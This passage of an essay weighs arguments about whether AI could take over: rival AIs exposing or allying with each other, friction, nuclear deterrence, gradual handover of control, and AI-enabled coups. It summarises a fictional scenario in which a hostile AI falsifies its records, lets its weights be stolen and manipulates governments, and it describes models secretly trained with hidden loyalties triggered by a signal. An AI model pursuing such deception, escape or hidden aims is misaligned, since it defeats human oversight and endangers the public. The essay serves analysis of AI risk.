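Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will often help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws first. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Developers can also examine the internals of an AI they suspect of deceiving them. But finding a flaw is faster than fixing it everywhere. If 99% of 100,000 organisations install a fix within a month, 1,000 remain open to attack. An attacker who got into all 1,000 could do serious damage, but would still be far from controlling the other 99,000.

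Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of the essay, saying it needs a deeper analysis. This is a large gap for the question of conquest. No regulator can take away an army's licence to operate, as it could a careless company's, and armies have unusually strong reasons to let their machines act quickly and without human approval.

### Would rival AIs expose each other?

An AI that wanted to control everything would threaten other AIs as well as people. It might have to beat humanity first and then all its rivals. If its chance of beating humanity doubled each year but the number of competing AIs, counting itself, tripled, its overall chance would fall by a third each year it waited. In that case it would do best to attack at once, with little hope of success, and people would learn from the failure. Any AI could also try to win people's trust by reporting another's plot. The waiting strategy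 in *AI 2027* would therefore be much riskier, because a plotter would have to fool other AIs for years as well as people.

But rivals can also make deals. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a story in which AIs both inform on rivals and make deals with them. The American government asks a trustworthy AI, Elara-3, and a hostile one, Agent-4, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and accuses Elara-3, so the experts can't be certain which is right. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway. By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy has allied with China's leading AI.

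The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that any of this would happen, but its author gives reasons why each side might have an advantage. An honest AI doesn't have to keep a false story consistent, and it can expect human help. A hostile AI can break laws and choose whichever kind of attack is hardest to defend against. It can also act without permission, while an AI that defers to people has to wait for an answer.

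In the story, Agent-4 does best where people are divided. It tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and more than a dozen governments start using it. It secretly helps criminals, then offers its services to the police, and frightened governments put it in charge of aiming their drones and missiles. The Spaniards in Mexico also gained power through allies who had their own reasons to fight. Even so, the AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they settle for a treaty that secretly gives them three-quarters of outer space. Daniel Kokotajlo says he finds these events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

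Division among governments would be an obstacle to switching off an AI that had spread. If thirty governments had computers that could run it, and each had a 95% chance of obeying an agreement to shut it down, the chance that all thirty would obey would be about 21%. The others could still cut off or bomb the data centres of a country that refused, but they would be attacking that country as well as the AI.

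### Trouble with other people

In his essay for The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus argues that isolated masterminds fail because they depend on other people. His example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned largely alone and in secret. Putin needed his spies to tell him who would resist and who would collaborate, but informants, spies and senior officers each told the next person up what that person wanted to hear, in what Elkus calls a "recursive chain of bullshit". Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, only the humans suffer from what Clausewitz called "friction", meaning everything that goes wrong between a plan and its result.

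This is a good criticism of stories in which every bribe works and every helper keeps quiet. An AI that hired people over the Internet would encounter fraudsters who took the money and did nothing, and it would learn about the world partly from fake accounts and invented statistics. Elkus also mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who coordinated to trick the companies' software into raising fares, though they still got their jobs from that software.

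An AI might avoid some of Putin's problems. It could send copies of itself to check what its informants said, and the copies would have no career to protect. It could also test its helpers on small jobs before trusting them with large ones.

Friction hinders defenders too. Elkus points out that public health authorities, despite their enormous knowledge and resources, failed to get Americans to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. He takes this as a sign that people are hard to control. But the same people might ignore a government that told them to stop using a dangerous AI, particularly an AI that did their accounts and talked to them every evening. Elkus admits that none of his objections decisively refutes the takeover scenarios.

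### Nuclear retaliation

An attacker trying to conquer a nuclear power by force would also face the threat of nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build a superintelligence because the first state to have one would gain a decisive military advantage. The paper says this advantage would require a sudden leap in military ability, because other states could keep up with gradual improvement or attack the project before it was finished. The superintelligence would also have to destroy its opponents' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

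The second condition is extremely hard to meet. Nuclear states hide part of their forces, often in submarines, so that enough will survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. If the surviving submarines fire 100 warheads and the attacker can shoot down each one with 99% reliability, there is still a 63% chance that at least one gets through. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need to stop each one with 99.95% reliability, using a system it could never fully test. A state that cares about its cities would probably not take the risk, however clever its AI was.

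An AI acting for itself might not care about cities, so the threat of retaliation might not deter it. It would need data centres and electricity, but the people firing the missiles would need those too, and many of the targets would be in their own countries. Those people would also have to know that they were under attack and by whom. An AI could try to make one state blame another, or try to take control of the weapons from inside, though hacking alone might not be enough to do that. Even in the AI Futures Project's story, neither hostile AI manages to break into any country's nuclear command.

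Nuclear weapons are a strong defence against open conquest by a state that has a superintelligence, a weaker defence against an AI that acts through people, and no defence against an AI that people have put in charge.

### How people could give control away

The route that needs no superhuman feat begins with ordinary business decisions.

1. A company lets an AI do some job because the AI is cheaper or better at it.
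2. Competitors do the same. If AI managers cut a firm's costs by a tenth, and prices then fall by a tenth, a rival with a 5% profit margin will lose money unless it uses them too.
3. The people who used to do the job retire or find other work, and nobody trains replacements.
4. The remaining managers still sign the decisions, but they rely on AI systems to tell them what the choices are and whether the last decision worked.
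5. Governments and armies follow, because they fear falling behind other governments and armies.
6. People now want to take back control but can't do so without shutting down their own food supply, banks and defences.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might lose their influence in this way even if no AI plotted against them. Governments and companies have treated people fairly well partly because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. If machines did both jobs, people might keep the right to vote, but rulers might lose much of their reason to respect the result.

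Grace's list compares AI systems with corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and can do things that no individual could. Yet people don't generally expect corporations to destroy the world. One explanation she considers is that corporations are made of humans, who can restrain them to some extent. For example, an employee can refuse an illegal order or talk to a journalist. A corporation that replaced its employees with AI systems would lose that restraint unless the AI's developers had built in a substitute.

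Some people have gained power by making themselves indispensable. The Frankish kings of the seventh century let officials called mayors of the palace run the kingdom for them. The mayors came to control the army and the royal estates, and in 751 one of them, Pepin, deposed the last king of the old dynasty and took the throne. Pepin didn't need to be a genius, but the process took generations, and he had land, soldiers and the pope's approval.

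There are several reasons to doubt that people would hand over power to AI. Grace notes that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees because employers can't tell what goals they have or how they will behave. Barak and Edelman think a sensible board is unlikely to follow an AI's long-term strategy blindly. Like a queen sacrifice in chess, the strategy might be explained only by a huge tree of possible moves and replies, and few directors would risk a company on that. But an AI could run a company without being its chief executive. If it prepares the figures, drafts the options and recommends the most profitable one, a board that agrees every time has in practice handed over control while believing it still makes the decisions.

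Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that companies will keep control of their AI systems because poorly controlled ones make too many costly errors. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and closed. They admit that social media turned out differently, because it is much harder to prove that a product caused the harm. When a car hits someone, everyone knows whose car it was. A slow loss of control over an economy would be more like the harm from social media, since no single decision would cause it and every company could say that it had only followed the others.

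They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, this would do little to stop people from handing over power voluntarily. A manager who lets an AI run a warehouse is acting in the company's interest, and the decision is usually a good one.

Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that people may have time to respond. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis as the claim that a long causal chain connects an improvement in AI to its effect on society. Each link gives people a chance to notice trouble and act. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. If AI systems made 1% of an economy's important decisions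 today and their share doubled every year, they would make 8% after three years and 64% after six. People who waited for clear signs of trouble might have only two or three years to act on them.

Governments could prepare by keeping staff who are trained to do essential work without AI, and by practising the switch, as hospitals practise for power cuts. These measures cost money every year and bring no benefit until something goes wrong, so competition would tend to remove them unless the law required them.

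### Seizing power with AI

People might also use AI to take power from other people, a danger that *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines. A person who wants to overthrow a government normally needs many others to cooperate, and they can refuse. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If a plan needs five units and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying, all five will obey only about a third of the time. If the units were armed robots loyal to one person, all five would obey.

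A president or general could openly have an AI system built to obey him rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him, then wait for the army and the civil service to adopt it. An official with sole access to the most capable AI could also use it to plan a coup and to hack or deceive anyone who might prevent it. Katzke and Futerman warn that an AI powerful enough to dominate other states would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for a democracy to survive.

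The plotter in these cases already has an office, a budget and people used to following his orders, all of which an AI on a rented server lacks. The main technical requirement is that machines do much of the army's and police's work, which they don't yet. Governments could make a coup harder by dividing control of military AI among several people, having outsiders search models for hidden loyalties, and training the models to refuse illegal orders. The search might fail, because a model could behave perfectly until it received a signal known only to the person it secretly served.

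A coup could also become a takeover by the AI itself. A dictator who has replaced his soldiers with machines no longer risks a human mutiny, but he depends completely on the machines. If they turned out to have other aims, he would have no human soldiers to help him stop them.

### An answer or a concession?

The weak form of the magic-genie objection is that nobody has shown how an AI could come to control people. Gradual delegation is one way this could happen, which answers that form of the objection. Each step has a known cause, and people can check how far delegation has gone by counting the decisions a company still makes without AI or estimating how long a power grid could run without it. Critics can still fairly say that nobody has shown the later steps to be likely.

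But if people hand over power themselves, much of what the critics said about power still holds. Patel argued that power comes mainly from authority and trust, and here people supply both. Pinker thought that an AI could do little without human cooperation, and here people give it all the cooperation it needs. An AI that was useful, cheap and hard to replace could win in this way without being more intelligent than the best humans.

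Greater intelligence would still help an AI become useful and hide any hostile aims, so delegation supports B to the extent that intelligence gets the AI its access. But access depends on what people decide, and two equally intelligent AIs could end up with very different amounts of power in countries with different laws. If people lost their influence without any AI seeking control, the result might be terrible, but it wouldn't be a conquest.

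Critics who accept this account of power can't use it to dismiss the danger. Someone who says people could always switch an AI off is predicting that people will keep the means to do so and will be willing to accept the losses from doing it, perhaps for decades and despite strong commercial and military pressure. That prediction needs evidence just as much as the claim that an AI would win.
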